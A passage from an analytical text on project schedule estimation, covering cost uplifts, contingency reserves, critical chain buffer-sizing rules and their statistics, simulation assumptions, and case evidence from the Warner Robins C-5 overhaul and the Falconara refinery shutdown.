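In a small test of the idea, Buehler and colleagues asked students to predict when they would finish a computer assignment. Students who only recalled when they had finished similar assignments were still too optimistic. Others also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. Their predictions were right on average, and were too late as often as too early, but individual predictions still missed by 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had no prompting.

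A correction like this is useful to an organisation that pays for many projects, because the errors partly cancel out in the total. It is less useful for choosing between projects because, as Eliasson and Fosgerau point out, adding the same uplift to every project leaves their ranking unchanged. An uplift improves the choice only if it varies by project type to reflect differences in past overruns.

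The success of uplifts is also easy to exaggerate. In the ten-project example, seven projects exceeded their original estimates. If the firm had added 60 percent to each estimate, only two would have overrun, but none would have finished sooner. A fall in overruns after a government introduces uplifts is therefore weak evidence of better management. A fair evaluation would also test whether final costs and durations had fallen relative to similar projects elsewhere.

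Uplifts are weakest against deliberate understatement. If a promoter knows that a project must come in at 100 days or less to win approval, and that officials will add 60 percent to the estimate, the promoter can submit 62.5 days. Flyvbjerg recognises that there is little demand for accurate forecasts when inaccuracy serves a purpose. To prevent this, officials would have to check the original estimate or forecast the total directly from past projects.

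### Who should hold the reserve

An organisation can set its reserve at a stated percentile and keep it outside the project manager's control. In the ten-project example, the sponsor might promise the customer 160 days, give the manager 120 and hold back 40. Everyone knows about the 40 days, so they are contingency and not padding, but the manager has to justify using them.

NASA uses a stricter standard called the joint confidence level, which is the chance that a project will meet both its budget and its date. A project with an 80 percent chance of meeting each would have only a 64 percent chance of meeting both if the two were independent. But late projects also tend to cost more, so the joint figure is usually between 64 and 80 percent.

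The common objection is that people will use up any reserve they know about. As a small example, the students given twice as long for a one-hour assignment took twice as long over it, and one of Magazinius and Feldt's interviewees described managers using up surpluses on unnecessary refinements. Having someone more senior hold the reserve should help, because asking for more time is embarrassing and finishing late without asking is worse. But a sponsor can't easily refuse more time for a half-built project, and a manager who knows this may treat the 40 days as already granted.

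A reserve that people use unnecessarily also distorts later forecasts. If projects that could have finished in 120 days take the full 160, the next planner who uses them as a reference class will find that such projects usually take 160 days, and will add a reserve on top of that.

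## How large a shared buffer should be

A shared buffer, whether a sponsor's reserve or a critical chain project buffer, can usually be smaller than the total of the margins people would want for their own tasks, because early finishes make up for some of the late ones. The saving depends mainly on how many tasks share the buffer and whether the same problem can delay several of them.

### Why pooling saves time

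Suppose four tasks take ten days each on average, with a standard deviation of five days. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 25 for each task. If the tasks are independent, so that a delay on one makes a delay on another no more likely, their variances add up to 100, and the standard deviation of the total is √100 = 10 days. Giving each task its own margin of two standard deviations would take ten days per task, or 40 in all. A shared margin of two standard deviations for the total would take 20 days.

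More generally, if n similar tasks would each need a margin of m days, they need n × m days in separate margins but only √n × m days in a shared one. The shared margin is half the separate total for four tasks, a quarter for 16 and a tenth for 100.

Pooling saves less when one task is much riskier than the others. If one task needs a margin of 20 days and ten others need one day each, the shared margin is √(20² + 10 × 1²) = 20.2 days. The ten smaller tasks add only about 0.2 days to the 20 that the riskiest task would need alone.

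Only tasks on the same chain share a buffer, and a large project may have a fairly short chain. In *Critical chain buffer sizing*, Tenera (2008) scheduled test networks of 30, 60 and 120 tasks and found that the critical chain contained 9 to 30 percent of the tasks.

### The main rules

Goldratt's rule, which researchers call cut and paste, sets the buffer at half the length of the chain. Newbold, who wrote an early book on critical chain, proposed a rule based on pooling. The planner subtracts each task's aggressive estimate from its safe one, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root as the buffer size.

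A planner can also size the buffer with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random duration for every task from a range the planner gives, works out when the project would finish, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 900 of the simulated projects finish by day 46, then day 46 is the P90 date, and a planner with a 30-day chain needs a 16-day buffer to promise that date.

Tukel, Rom and Eksioglu added two more rules in *An investigation of buffer sizing techniques in critical chain scheduling* (2006). Both start from the standard deviation of the chain. One allows for how heavily the project uses its people and equipment, and the other for how many tasks depend on earlier ones. The table gives both formulas as stated in *A Multi-Criteria Approach to Optimal Buffer Sizing in the Critical Chain Method* (Popović-Miletić, Ćirović and Pamučar, 2026). A is a task's aggressive estimate,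 S is its safe estimate and σ is the standard deviation of its duration.

| Rule | Buffer |
|---|---|
| Half the chain (cut and paste) | ½ × ΣA |
| Root of the summed squares | √Σ(S − A)² |
| Monte Carlo percentile | Simulated finish at the chosen percentile − scheduled finish |
| Resource tightness | K × √Σσ², where K = resources used / resources available |
| Network density | H × √Σσ², where H = 1 + preceding tasks / tasks in the chain |

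For the four-task software project, half the chain is 15 days. The planner removed 10, 8, 6 and 6 days of safety, so the root-square rule gives almost the same buffer size, √(100 + 64 + 36 + 36) = 15.4 days.

The two rules give different buffers for a chain of sixteen tasks, made of four such sets one after another. The chain is 120 days long, so half of it is 60 days, but the root-square buffer is √(4 × 236) = 30.7 days. When safe estimates are double the aggressive ones and the tasks are of similar length, the root-square buffer is about the length of the chain divided by the square root of the number of tasks. That is half the chain only when there are four tasks. With fewer tasks, the root-square rule gives the larger buffer. For the eight-day test data task, which has a feeding chain to itself, it gives eight days instead of four.

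### How much protection the buffers give

The next table shows the approximate chance of finishing by the promised date if the tasks are independent, the halved estimates are true medians, and each task has the same relative spread as the ten-day example task.

| Chain | Rule | Buffer (days) | Chance of finishing on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, 30 days | Half the chain | 15.0 | 88% |
| Four tasks, 30 days | Root-square | 15.4 | 89% |
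| Sixteen tasks, 120 days | Half the chain | 60.0 | 98% |
| Sixteen tasks, 120 days | Root-square | 30.7 | 80% |

A P90 promise would need a buffer of about 16 days for the short chain and 40 for the long one. On the long chain, the root-square rule gives too small a buffer and the other rule too large a one. The root-square buffer falls short because the planner added up medians, and these tasks take 13 percent longer than their medians on average. The sixteen-task chain therefore takes 136 days on average, which uses up 16 days of the buffer. This average overrun grows in proportion to the length of the chain, faster than the square root the rule uses.

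Planning from averages avoids this problem, but the root-square rule still gives less protection than Newbold thought. He took the gap between a task's average and its P90 to be about two standard deviations, which would give the chain about a 98 percent chance of finishing on time. Herroelen and Leus showed that for lognormal durations the gap is typically between 0.05 and 1.5 standard deviations. For the example task it is 1.27, so a long chain of such tasks would have about a 90 percent chance of finishing on time.

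The right chance of finishing on time, whether 80, 90 or 98 percent, depends on what lateness costs. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) derive the best chance as β/(α + β), where β is the cost of finishing a day late and α is the daily cost of having started the work, such as money tied up in materials or wages for people who are waiting. The same ratio gave an individual's best quote, but here the costs fall on the project. If β is four times α, the sixteen-task project needs a P80 buffer of about 31 days. If β is nine times α, it needs the P90 buffer of 40 days.

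### When the same cause delays many tasks

All these savings depend on independence. An unfamiliar system, an inexperienced team or a slow customer can make most of a project's tasks late together, and then few early finishes are left to offset the delays. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 when two tasks' delays are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, the shared margin becomes:

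buffer = m × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

For sixteen tasks with margins of 7.5 days each, the buffer is 30 days when ρ is zero and 7.5 × √(16 × 5.5), or about 70 days, when ρ is 0.3. The correlation matters more on longer chains because the number of pairs of tasks grows much faster than the number of tasks.

| Tasks of 7.5 days | Half the chain | Shared margin, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
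| 4 | 15 | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| 16 | 60 | 30 | 47 | 70 |
| 64 | 240 | 60 | 162 | 268 |

If the tasks are independent, the buffer falls from half the chain to an eighth of it as the number of tasks rises from four to 64. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, it never falls below 55 percent of the chain. Goldratt's rule of half the chain is about right for a long chain when the correlation is 0.25. The rule may therefore work better in practice than the pooling argument suggests, though it doesn't take the correlation into account.

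In *The effect of systemic errors on optimal project buffers* (2005), Trietsch objected to the independence assumption. The assumption leads planners to conclude that a project with a long chain of tasks needs hardly any buffer, which he called damaging. He showed that if all of a project's estimates share a bias, a planner who wants a high chance of finishing on time needs a buffer of at least some fixed fraction of the project. The planner can work out that fraction from past projects.

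Trietsch and Baker express the shared part as a single factor. Each task takes B × X days, where X varies independently from task to task and B is the same for every task in a project but differs between projects. If a firm's projects vary by 20 percent because of B, the relative uncertainty of a project's total time can't fall below 20 percent, no matter how many tasks the project contains.

Trietsch and Baker tested this on two groups of finished projects by adding up the times of all the tasks in each project. For nine projects under one manager, they calculated a limit that each project's total should have had a 90 percent chance of staying within if the tasks were independent and the estimates unbiased. Eight of the nine exceeded it. When they instead set the limits from the record of the other projects in the group, eight of the nine stayed within them. Most of the improvement came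 from correcting for optimism.

The other group shows the effect of a shared factor more clearly, because its estimates were less biased. Three of its five projects had extreme totals, two low and one high, and under the independent model each had less than a 1 percent chance of being so extreme. Five projects is a small sample, but three such results would be very unlikely if the tasks were independent.

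A simulation of individual tasks still has this problem if it draws their durations independently. *The Hidden Biases in Production Planning* reports that simulations of individual tasks significantly underestimated actual outcomes in building ammonia plants, partly because they missed rare but very long delays.

### When the estimates are biased

A shared bias can use up most of the buffer even if chance delays cancel out perfectly. If each of the sixteen 7.5-day tasks takes 20 percent longer than estimated, the bias alone uses 16 × 1.5 = 24 days of the 30-day buffer, leaving six days for ordinary variation.

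Geekie and Steyn (2008), in *Buffer sizing for the critical chain project management method*, found the same weakness in their experiments. The root-square rule performed well when the estimates had no bias, but its performance was "unacceptably poor" when they did. Setting the buffer at half the chain's length generally made it too large. Without bias, and with some kinds of bias, how much buffer projects used didn't depend on the average length of the chain, which is another reason not to make the buffer proportional to length.

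A 20 percent overrun on every task is a different kind of bias, because the days lost do grow with the length of the chain. If the variation also grows by 20 percent, the sixteen-task project needs a buffer of 60 days, 24 for the overrun and 36 for chance, which happens to be half the chain. A four-task project with the same bias needs 24 days, 6 for the overrun and 18 for chance, but the rule gives it only 15.

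It is better to allow for bias and variation separately. Leach (2003), in *Schedule and cost buffer sizing*, defines bias as the one-sided tendency of projects to overrun their plans and recommends sizing buffers to allow for it. A planner can estimate the average overrun from finished projects, as in reference class forecasting, and then add a margin for variation. With more tasks, the margin becomes a smaller share of the schedule, but the average overrun remains the same share.

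Critical chain planners expect the opposite bias, assuming that people pad the estimates they submit. Trietsch and Baker found no such bias in any of their sets of field data and call halving the estimates "arbitrary and reckless". If the estimates totalling 60 days in the four-task plan had been true medians, the work would take 68 days on average, but the critical chain plan would promise it in 45. No rule for sizing the buffer would help much, because the planner would already have made the mistake of halving the estimates.

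Individual projects can still be padded. Trietsch and Baker plot the task times of one residential construction project and correct them for early finishes that people had apparently reported as on time. In their fitted figures, the typical task took about 76 percent of its estimated time. A buffer that suited this project would have been far too small for most of the nine projects above, so one fixed rule is unlikely to suit them all.

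### Herroelen and Leus's experiment

Herroelen and Leus simulated critical chain on a standard set of 110 test networks. Each network had seven to 50 tasks sharing up to three types of resource. They drew each task's duration at random from a lognormal distribution whose mean was the planned duration and whose standard deviation was 75 to 125 percent of that mean, compared with 53 percent for the example task.

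They also varied five choices a planner has to make, with two options for each. They ran every network five times under each of the 32 combinations, for a total of 17,600 simulated projects.

| Choice | What Herroelen and Leus found |
|---|---|
| Search for the best task order, or use a simple priority rule | The search shortened projects by 4.45% |
| Size buffers by half the chain, or by the root-square rule | Half the chain could seriously oversize the buffer, and the root-square rule gained more on larger projects |
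| Keep the critical chain's tasks in series, or allow their order to change | Keeping them in series lengthened projects, especially large ones |
| Hold the first tasks until their scheduled start, or let them start earlier | Little effect on project length |
| Reschedule at every decision point, or only when a project exceeds a buffer | If the chain stayed in series, frequent rescheduling shortened projects considerably |

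The buffer rule affects the promise, while the other four choices can affect how long the work takes. The results also bear on the dispute over whether to keep the critical chain fixed. In Herroelen and Leus's simulations, regularly updating both the schedule and the critical chain gave the shortest projects and the most accurate forecasts during the work. However, the simulations included the benefit of rescheduling but not the loss of focus that worried its opponents.

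In a smaller comparison, Herroelen and Leus planned the projects using mean, median and modal task durations. Means gave the safest promises, because only means add up to the right total. The difference is large for tasks as variable as theirs. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the median is 71 percent of the mean, and a chain whose medians add up to 120 days will take 170 days on average. A 60-day buffer would then leave only ten days to spare on average.

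The finding that a buffer of half the chain's length is too large therefore comes from projects planned with unbiased averages, with durations drawn separately for each task. A planner who adds up median durations, or whose tasks tend to run late together, could need all of that buffer.

### Fitting the buffers into the schedule

Feeding buffers can cause delay even when their size seems reasonable. To make room for one, a planner must start the side chain earlier, which may give one person two tasks at the same time. Herroelen and Leus complain that the early books on critical chain didn't explain how to resolve such conflicts. Moving tasks until they fit can lengthen the project considerably, and rescheduling everything can produce a different critical chain.

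Cui and Hao, in *The calculation of buffer size considering activity schedule risk*, give an example with twelve tasks and a 19-day critical chain. Adding root-square feeding buffers created a new resource conflict, which opened a gap in the chain and lengthened it to 21 days. With a three-day project buffer, this moved the promised finish from day 22 to day 24. Their alternative gives buffer days to the tasks where a late start is likely and expensive. They tested it only on this network, in simulations with a fixed deadline of 25 days. It raised the share of projects that finished on time from 82.5 to 89.3 percent at the lowest level of uncertainty. At the highest level, the gain was less than three percentage points, and little more than half the projects finished on time with either method.

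Herroelen and Leus also object that planners size the project buffer from the critical chain before adding the feeding buffers, even though feeding buffers can make a different path the longest. *Buffer Sizing in Critical Chain Project Management with Network Decomposition*, by She, Chen and Hall, reverses this order. Its procedure sizes the feeding buffers so that no side chain becomes longer than the critical chain, then calculates the project buffer from the whole network. On 90 generated projects with 150 tasks each, and on data from one real project, the procedure predicted project length more accurately than five older methods and needed much smaller feeding buffers.

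### Comparing the rules on the same project

Other comparisons mostly agree that setting the buffer at half the chain gives long plans. Tenera found that this rule generally produced the largest project buffers, while simulated P95 buffers were generally the smallest. Tukel and colleagues found that their two rules produced smaller feeding buffers than either older rule and still protected the finishing date well enough. In *Buffer Sizing Methods to Compare Critical Chain Project Management with Critical Path* (Shurrab and Abbasi, 2016), critical chain saved an average of 13 percent of the duration with root-square buffers, but overestimated it by about 2 percent with buffers of half the chain. Results varied widely around both averages.

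The rules can give very different buffer sizes for the same project. Popović-Miletić and colleagues applied four of them to a residential building project with a critical chain of 52.5 days, compared with 90 days for the ordinary critical path plan.

| Rule | Project buffer (days) | Planned duration (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Root-square | 17.9 | 70.4 |
| Network density | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Half the chain | 26.3 | 78.8 |
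| Resource tightness | 71.9 | 124.4 |

The last figure seems to reflect a problem with the formula. Resource tightness multiplies the standard deviation by K, and network density multiplies the same standard deviation by H, which is never less than one. K must therefore have been more than 3.6, although a project can't normally use 3.6 times the resources it has.

Popović-Miletić and colleagues ranked the root-square rule first of four, but all seven of their criteria measured the length of the project or its buffers, and shorter was always better. A plan with no buffers would have beaten all four rules. The ranking therefore doesn't show a manager which promised completion date the builders could meet.

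### Buffers that change during the project

Recent research has concentrated on adjusting the buffer as work proceeds, and the pooling argument is a good reason to do so. After twelve of the sixteen tasks in the long chain, a quarter of the work remains, but by the root-square rule it needs √236 = 15.4 days of buffer, half of the original 30.7. A project that has completed 75 percent of the chain and used 75 percent of the buffer has a burn rate of 1, so the usual fever chart shows it as yellow, although it has only 7.7 days of buffer left, half of what it needs.

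Meng and Bu (2025), in *Multi-project buffer setting and dynamic monitoring of a critical chain*, reset the warning levels according to progress and compare them with the remaining buffer whenever a task on the chain finishes. In simulations of several projects at a Chinese software company, their method gave fewer false warnings than two older monitoring methods.

Meng and Bu also give larger buffers to more valuable projects. They multiply a project's buffer by one plus the difference between its share of the total net benefit and the average share. If three projects provide 50, 30 and 20 percent of the benefit, their 15-day buffers become 17.5, 14.5 and 13 days. The formula isn't based on the cost of a late day, though a firm may well want more protection where lateness costs more.

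Another part of their model is harder to defend. It divides the gap between a task's optimistic and most likely times by the gap between its optimistic and pessimistic times, and treats a low ratio as a sign that the task will finish on time. For a task with times of 8, 10 and 20 days, the ratio is 2/12, or 0.17. If durations follow a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line to the most likely time and falls in a straight line after it, 0.17 is also the chance of finishing within ten days. A low ratio then means that the task will probably take longer than its most likely time.

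Xu and Bai (2024), in *A hybrid approach based on critical chain for project buffer consumption prediction*, forecast how much buffer the coming tasks will use, so that a manager doesn't have to wait for the delay to happen. Wang (2025) weights the buffers in equipment manufacturing by each task's risk and position in the project.

On building sites, scans of the work can supply the data. *Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Cost Estimation and Probabilistic Schedule Control* (2025) describes a mid-rise building project in Texas in which a computer model revised the expected duration of each activity every week. By week 16, the project had used eight of its 15 days of feeding buffer and six of its 20 days of project buffer. In *Simulation-Based Validation of an Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Predictive Construction Control* (2025), the weekly P50 and P80 forecasts converged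 on the actual finish at 128 days.

Forecasts should converge as a project nears its end, because less work remains uncertain. A better test would compare how early these forecasts and an experienced site manager's became accurate. The unused 14 days don't show that the buffer was too large, since most projects with a P90 buffer should have some of it left. To judge the size, a firm would need to know how many of its projects used up their buffers.

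### What the simulations assume about behaviour

Most of these simulations draw a task's duration without regard to the project buffer or the task's estimate, so neither can affect how fast people work. A larger buffer changes only the promised date. The simulations can therefore test whether a buffer covers a given amount of variation, but not Goldratt's claim that people waste the safety time in their own tasks.

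They also tend to assume that people pass on early finishes. Cui and Hao, for example, have each task start as soon as possible. Suppose instead that everyone on the sixteen-task chain holds finished work until its planned duration is up. A task with a ten-day median then takes 12.8 days on average. The chain takes an average of 154 days, so an ordinary project uses up the 30.7-day buffer.

This can happen in practice. In one group of nine projects, nobody recorded any task as finishing early, so Trietsch and Baker also turned every early finish in their simulation into an on-time one. In a set of software projects they studied, the habit was moderate overall but much stronger under one of the six managers.

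Simulations can also exaggerate delay. Herroelen and Leus point out that managers may respond to a shrinking buffer with overtime or an extra shift, so the last half of a task's work might take only a fifth of the task's total time. Most models leave out this response and its cost.

Simulated buffer sizes also depend on the distribution chosen for task times. Tenera used triangular distributions in which no task could take more than twice its most likely time. In the field data that Trietsch and Baker cite, the standard deviation of task times was typically about as large as the mean, which made much longer delays fairly common. Buffers sized by simulating tasks with a fixed maximum will probably be too small for such work.

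Sizing the buffer from the firm's own finished projects avoids some of these assumptions, because the records already reflect delayed starts, hidden early finishes and overtime. But people on those projects were working to task deadlines. If removing the deadlines changes how people work, as critical chain planners intend, a buffer based on the old records may be too large, and the firm will need results from projects run without task deadlines to correct it.

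## Whether critical chain works in practice

Critical chain saves time only if people would otherwise have wasted it. Psychologists have used tasks lasting minutes to test whether people waste spare time, and records of finished projects contain clues about tasks lasting weeks. Most evidence about the whole method comes from reports by organisations that adopted it.

### Whether people use up spare time

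The social psychologist Elliot Aronson began studying Parkinson's law after spending three weeks on a lecture he could have written in three hours, according to TIME. In an experiment he and Gerard published in 1966, one group of students had five minutes to prepare a talk on smoking and another had 15. Both groups then did a similar task with no time limit. The first group took about five minutes, and the second took eight on average.

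The longer allowance had apparently convinced the second group that such a job needed more time. Even so, these students cut their time from 15 minutes to eight as soon as they could choose. If project staff behave the same way, a manager who removes their spare time will recover much of it, though people used to long allowances may stay slower for a while.

Brannon, Hershberger and Brock (1999), in *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law*, thought that all earlier experiments demonstrating the law in individuals were flawed. In their own experiment, students expected to judge four sets of photographs of faces. Before the third set, the experimenters told some students that the fourth was cancelled. Those students took longer over the third set than students who still expected a fourth. The result held in two exact repeats and in another study that used phrases instead of photographs.

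These students slowed down because they had less work ahead of them, not because of a later deadline. Managers who adopt critical chain also reduce the number of projects under way, which may leave people with less work waiting and so slow them down too.

Bryan and Locke (1967) described Parkinson's law as an effect of goal setting, in which people treat a time limit as a goal and pace themselves to meet it. Locke and Gary Latham later studied logging crews, who produced wood faster when the mills would take deliveries on only one or two days a week. This shows that people can speed up paid work when time is short. But the crews were paid by the piece, so they would have lost money by going slowly, and they may not have been able to keep up that pace all week.

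Chicago Booth's *This Deadline-Related Mistake May Be Costing You Money* describes another experiment, by Goswami and Urminsky, in which people completed online jigsaw puzzles under various deadlines. Those with longer deadlines took only slightly longer, but people acting as managers expected them to take much longer and thought a later deadline meant a larger task. Most of these managers then chose an expensive flat fee for workers who had more time. A manager who sees a long allowance may therefore overestimate both the work and the time people are wasting.

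The evidence on late starts gives critical chain mixed support. Buehler and colleagues' students finished a short assignment later when its deadline was later, as student syndrome would predict. But in Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), people paid to proofread three texts found more errors and handed in their work with less delay when each text had its own deadline than when there was one deadline at the end. Critical chain planners remove intermediate deadlines and rely instead on daily questions and a colleague waiting for the work, which the proofreaders didn't have.

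### Finishes that pile up at the due date

If people on a project hand over work as soon as it is ready, few tasks should take exactly as long as planned. *Empirical Perspective on Activity Durations for Project-Management Simulation Studies* (Colin and Vanhoucke, 2015) examines the records of a commercial building project with 71 activities. Of these, 35 took exactly the planned time, 14 finished early and 22 finished late. The project took 360 working days instead of the planned 291.

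The same pattern appears in a larger set of records from Belgian companies, mostly in construction and IT. *A Statistical Method for Estimating Activity Uncertainty Parameters to Improve Project Forecasting* (2019) covers 97 projects with genuine time records. In 14 of them, every activity finished exactly on time. For the other 83, one version of the analysis fitted a plausible distribution only after removing an average of 46 percent of a project's activities, all recorded as on time.

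When a task is recorded as finishing exactly on time, people may have held back finished work or stretched it to fill the time. Rounding can produce the same record, because in a weekly log a five-day task counts as one week whether it takes four days or six. *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core* (Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues, 2012) therefore corrects field data for both rounding and hidden early finishes. Some tasks really do finish on the planned day. Where every activity in a project is recorded as exactly on time, someone may have copied the plan into the record.

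Baker and Trietsch (2010), in *Research Notes for Appendix A*, think that people mostly hide early finishes and that the work itself doesn't expand. Their data support this so far, but in one of their two sets of projects all the estimates were in whole months and nearly all the results in whole weeks. They ask other researchers to check the finding.

An organisation can recover days that people spend polishing, but not days that they quietly spend on other necessary work, as the teams Matsubara and colleagues studied did.

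If the building project's estimates had been P80 to P90 figures, as Goldratt assumed, between seven and 14 of its 71 activities should have run late, but 22 did. The typical estimate was closer to P70. This isn't conclusive, since people who start late can miss even a generous deadline, but the project's records don't support the idea that half of each estimate was spare.

### Whether everyone overestimates by the same factor

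Raz, Barnes and Dvir (2003), in *A critical look at critical chain project management*, objected that advocates had assumed this spare time existed without showing that it did. The method assumes that everybody overestimates by some fixed factor and then lets the work fill the time. According to Grant and Gergely (2012), in *Critical chain project management*, Raz and colleagues found no scientific evidence for either part of that assumption. Filiatrault and Peterson report that many project managers also don't believe safety makes up 40 to 50 percent of their estimates.

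Colin and Vanhoucke's results support the objection. They tried to fit a distribution to the ratio of actual to planned time for the activities in each of 24 projects, and succeeded for 13. The table shows six of the 13. The last column gives the percentage of activities that would finish within half their estimate, calculated from the fitted figures. It should be about 50 percent if halving gives a true P50.

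| Project | Typical actual time as a share of the estimate | Activities finished within half the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Office finishing works (1) | 41% | 64% |
| Office finishing works (3) | 51% | 49% |
| Family residence | 97% | 10% |
| Timber house | 131% | 7% |
| Patient transport system | 160% | Under 1% |
| Organisational development | 286% | 28% |

Halving the estimates would have worked almost perfectly for one of the office projects and very badly for the houses. In eight of the 13 projects, the typical activity took longer than its estimate. Most of the projects were probably faster than these figures suggest, because the fit usually leaves out every activity recorded as on time, and some of those may have finished early. But that is unlikely to explain a range from 41 to 286 percent. A firm needs to know how much spare time its own estimates contain before it tries to remove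 it.

Stratton (2009), in *Critical Chain Project Management Theory and Practice*, defends the method but concedes that the usual buffer rule has no scientific basis. He argues that the rule's simplicity has some value and that a more complicated rule may not add much. He also quotes Trietsch, who responded to Goldratt's claim that the method works by saying that success shows only that the flawed assumptions aren't fatal. The method could shorten projects for reasons that have little to do with padding, so its results need to be examined separately.

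### The C-5 overhaul at Warner Robins

The best-known case is the Warner Robins Air Logistics Center, a US Air Force depot in Georgia that repairs and overhauls C-5 transport aircraft. *Warner Robins Air Logistics Center Streamlines Aircraft Repair and Overhaul* (Srinivasan, Best and Chandrasekaran, 2007) reports that the depot introduced critical chain in 2005, over eight months and without extra resources, and that five more aircraft returned to service.

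The planners halved the original estimate, sized the buffers by the usual rule, and put a feeding buffer on each of the 120 paths that joined the critical chain. Staff had training beforehand.

INFORMS's *Warner Robins Air Logistics Center* (2006), the citation for an operations research prize, reports that the depot first cut its repair time from 360 days to 250 with lean methods, which aim to remove wasted steps, and then to 160 with critical chain. More than half of the reduction therefore came before critical chain.

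The second stage still reduced the time by 36 percent. If the original estimate was 250 days, the plan would have been 125 days of work and a buffer of 62.5 days. An overhaul that took 160 days would have used 35 days of that buffer, or 56 percent. The plan would have worked, although the job took 28 percent longer than the halved estimate.

The starting and finishing figures are both uncertain. Housman's Air Force news report, *C-5 team pushes planes to warfighters faster*, describes an aircraft that left the depot on February 3 after a record 159 days. The previous record was 171 days, and the same process had taken "200-plus" days the year before. The reduction would be about 20 percent if it started from 200 days. If 159 days was still the record when the depot won the prize, its average can't have been 160 days, so INFORMS may have been comparing a typical overhaul with one of the best.

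The financial benefit is also hard to interpret. INFORMS credits the work with saving taxpayers $50 million a year, while Srinivasan and colleagues estimate $49.8 million a year in extra revenue for a military transport fund. If other parts of the military pay that revenue, it isn't a saving to taxpayers. The extra aircraft were still clearly valuable in wartime.

The comparison is between the same depot before and after critical chain, so other changes around that time could have contributed. *Leaner, Meaner Depots* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) reports that in January 2005 managers there asked staff to work overtime and skip unnecessary steps so that a gunship would be ready for the Iraqi elections. It describes the war as a powerful motivator. The gunship was a different type of aircraft, but the same urgency would probably have affected the C-5 staff too. The lean improvements may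 also have continued to save time after critical chain began.

Three people wrote the main account, one from a university, one from the depot and one from Realization Technologies, a company that helps organisations adopt critical chain. People who ran the change know the details best, but the last two had an interest in its success.

The depot's managers also wanted to use the method on another aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Robins Extends C-5 Process to C-130* describes a plan to cut the time for C-130 overhauls, then about 180 days, by 30 percent. Some of the maintenance staff objected, partly because of the aircraft's age. An older aircraft may have more faults that staff can find only by taking it apart, which makes its overhaul less predictable. It is harder to establish how long the C-5 gains lasted, because later results at the depot reflect more than critical chain. In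 2012 an Air Force reorganisation required it to adopt a new approach to maintenance, as the magazine reports in *Depot Redirection*.

### The refinery shutdown at Falconara

The second detailed case comes from an oil refinery at Falconara Marittima in Italy, where a plant turns fuel into gas and burns the gas to generate electricity. Such a plant has to shut down for maintenance, and it loses output every day it is stopped. In 2009, Bevilacqua, Ciarapica and Giacchetta described how the refinery used critical chain to plan one of these shutdowns.

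The planners sized the project and feeding buffers by adding up the risk along each chain, so the case doesn't test Goldratt's rule of making each buffer half the length of its chain.

The researchers compared the shutdown with a similar one at the same plant a year earlier, which the refinery had planned with the critical path method. Grant and Gergely report that with critical chain, tasks took considerably less time, completion dates were more reliable and the schedule needed fewer changes.

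Using the same plant removes many differences between the two projects. But the staff had done a similar job a year before, and people usually do better the second time. The condition of the equipment can also vary between shutdowns. Shorter task durations are weak evidence if they are planned durations, because planners who use critical chain deliberately shorten task estimates. The more reliable dates are better evidence, though one earlier shutdown can't show how much the dates would have varied anyway.

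### The effect of running fewer projects at once

Critical chain changes several things together, and the change most likely to shorten projects quickly is running fewer of them at once, which has nothing to do with estimates. In Goldratt's later guide to the method, which Stratton reproduces in part, managers first cut the number of live projects by 25 percent. They then use the freed capacity to prepare each project fully before releasing it, and only after that do they plan with critical chains and buffers.

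The average time a project spends under way equals the number of projects under way divided by the rate at which the organisation finishes them. Suppose a depot overhauls 20 aircraft a year and has 14 in the building at any time. Each overhaul then takes 14/20 of a year, or about 256 days. If managers bring aircraft in later, so that only nine are in the building, and the depot still finishes 20 a year, each overhaul takes about 164 days. Without any change to estimates, these illustrative figures nearly match the reported fall from 250 days to 160 and the five extra aircraft in service.

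The depot would still finish 20 aircraft a year only if the other five had been waiting for mechanics, or if switching between aircraft had wasted as much time as it saved. Grant and Gergely report that the real depot also took on more maintenance work. Since it had no extra resources, this suggests it became more efficient as well as working on fewer aircraft at once.

Advocates could fairly reply that limiting live projects is part of their method, so any gain from it counts in critical chain's favour. A manager who only wants to finish sooner may not care which part helped. But that gain doesn't show whether people had padded their estimates, and an organisation might get most of it without halving any estimates. Grant and Gergely cite simulations by Cohen, Mandelbaum and Shtub that compared buffer management with other ways of controlling several projects, including a fixed limit on the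 number under way. Some of the alternatives did as well as buffer management, or sometimes better.

There may also be a limit to how much managers should reduce multitasking. Raz and colleagues cite research in which people who worked on two or three projects at once performed better than those with only one, possibly because they had something to do when one project stalled.

Cutting the number of live projects can also shorten recorded project times without getting the work to customers sooner. An aircraft can keep flying while it waits to enter the depot, so a shorter overhaul is a real benefit even if it starts later. But a customer waiting for new software can't use it until it's finished. If managers freeze the project for three months and then finish it in six instead of nine, its recorded duration falls by a third even though the customer receives the software on the same day.

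A company with many similar teams could separate the two effects. It could limit live projects in every team, then introduce halved estimates and shared buffers in teams chosen at random, and measure the time from the customer's request to delivery. If those teams delivered no sooner than the others, halving estimates and sharing buffers would have added little to the effect of limiting projects. None of the published cases described here made this comparison.

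### Who reports success

Grant and Gergely found 38 articles on critical chain in peer-reviewed English-language journals from 1997 to 2009. Only two, on Warner Robins and Falconara, were thorough studies of an organisation using the method. Most of the others explained critical chain, criticised it, refined techniques such as buffer sizing or applied the ideas to new fields, often with invented data. Publication peaked in 2005 and then declined, although the main question, whether critical chain works in practice, was still open.

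Recent studies are more numerous. Martins, Benetti and colleagues (2025) reviewed 62 studies of critical chain in organisations that run several projects at once, in *Systematic Review on the Use of CCPM in Project Management*. But much of the recent work, including that of Meng and Bu, tests new buffers in simulations, which can't show how real teams behave, so the number of studies is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence on this point.

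Stratton's own research followed a British construction company that was adopting critical chain using Goldratt's guide. The interim findings largely supported the guide's reasoning, with minor reservations, but the company had not yet begun to plan its projects together. Support for the reasoning behind each step is also weaker evidence that critical chain works than a measured fall in project time would be.

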